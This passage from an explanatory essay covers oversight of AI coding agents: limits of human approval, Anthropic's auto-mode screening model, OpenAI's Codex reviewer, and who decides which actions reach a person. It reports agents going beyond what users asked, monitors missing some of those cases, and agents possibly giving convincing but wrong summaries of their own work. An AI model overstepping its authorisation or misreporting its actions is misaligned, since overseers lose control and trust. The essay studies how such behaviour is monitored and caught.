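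Clear wording isn't enough, however. Everyone in Yan's experiment saw plain descriptions that included the recipient, the amount or the data involved, and they still approved many excessive actions. A summary can also be wrong, particularly when an agent summarises its own work. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through its code. An agent that misunderstood the code could draw a convincing but incorrect diagram. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw record of their actions.

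### A second model as the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team plans. This mode replaces most approvals by people with approvals by a model. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. A screening model checks the remaining actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

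Anthropic reported in March that the two checks together blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

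In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the screening model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped to 89.6%. This is weak evidence of how much a careful expert would add, and Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably" a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

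Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer reduced how often Codex stopped for human approval by a factor of about 200. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, the reviewer rejected 7, and 3 reached a person. It denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating their own products, and both warn that screening doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic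 still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who decides what needs a person

Yan points out that an automated filter makes the decisions users haven't specified. Whoever designs the filter also determines which questions people never see. Anthropic's standard rules cover actions such as leaking data, destroying files, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. They are sensible for protecting a company's computers, but an action can satisfy all of them and still be unfair to someone.

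A filter that looks for irreversible actions on the computer will miss harm that starts when people use the result. Auto mode doesn't screen the bank's new line of code, for example, because it is an edit inside the project, which developers can review and undo. The bank can restore the old code in seconds, but that won't return the house an applicant lost because of a refused loan.

Defenders of filtering can reply that a permission prompt for every edit wouldn't have protected the applicant either, since the developer would probably have approved this one along with the others. People can also decide in advance what the filter must refer to them. The bank could require someone from its lending department to approve any change to how the system counts missed payments. That person would be judging a rule and could answer for it, as a committee can for its kidney allocation policy.

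This works only for problems the bank foresees. To find others, it could have people review a random sample of the actions the filter lets through. But if 5 of 10,000 actions raise a serious ethical question, a 1% sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The bank would do better to check all changes to the code that decides about applicants, and sample the rest.
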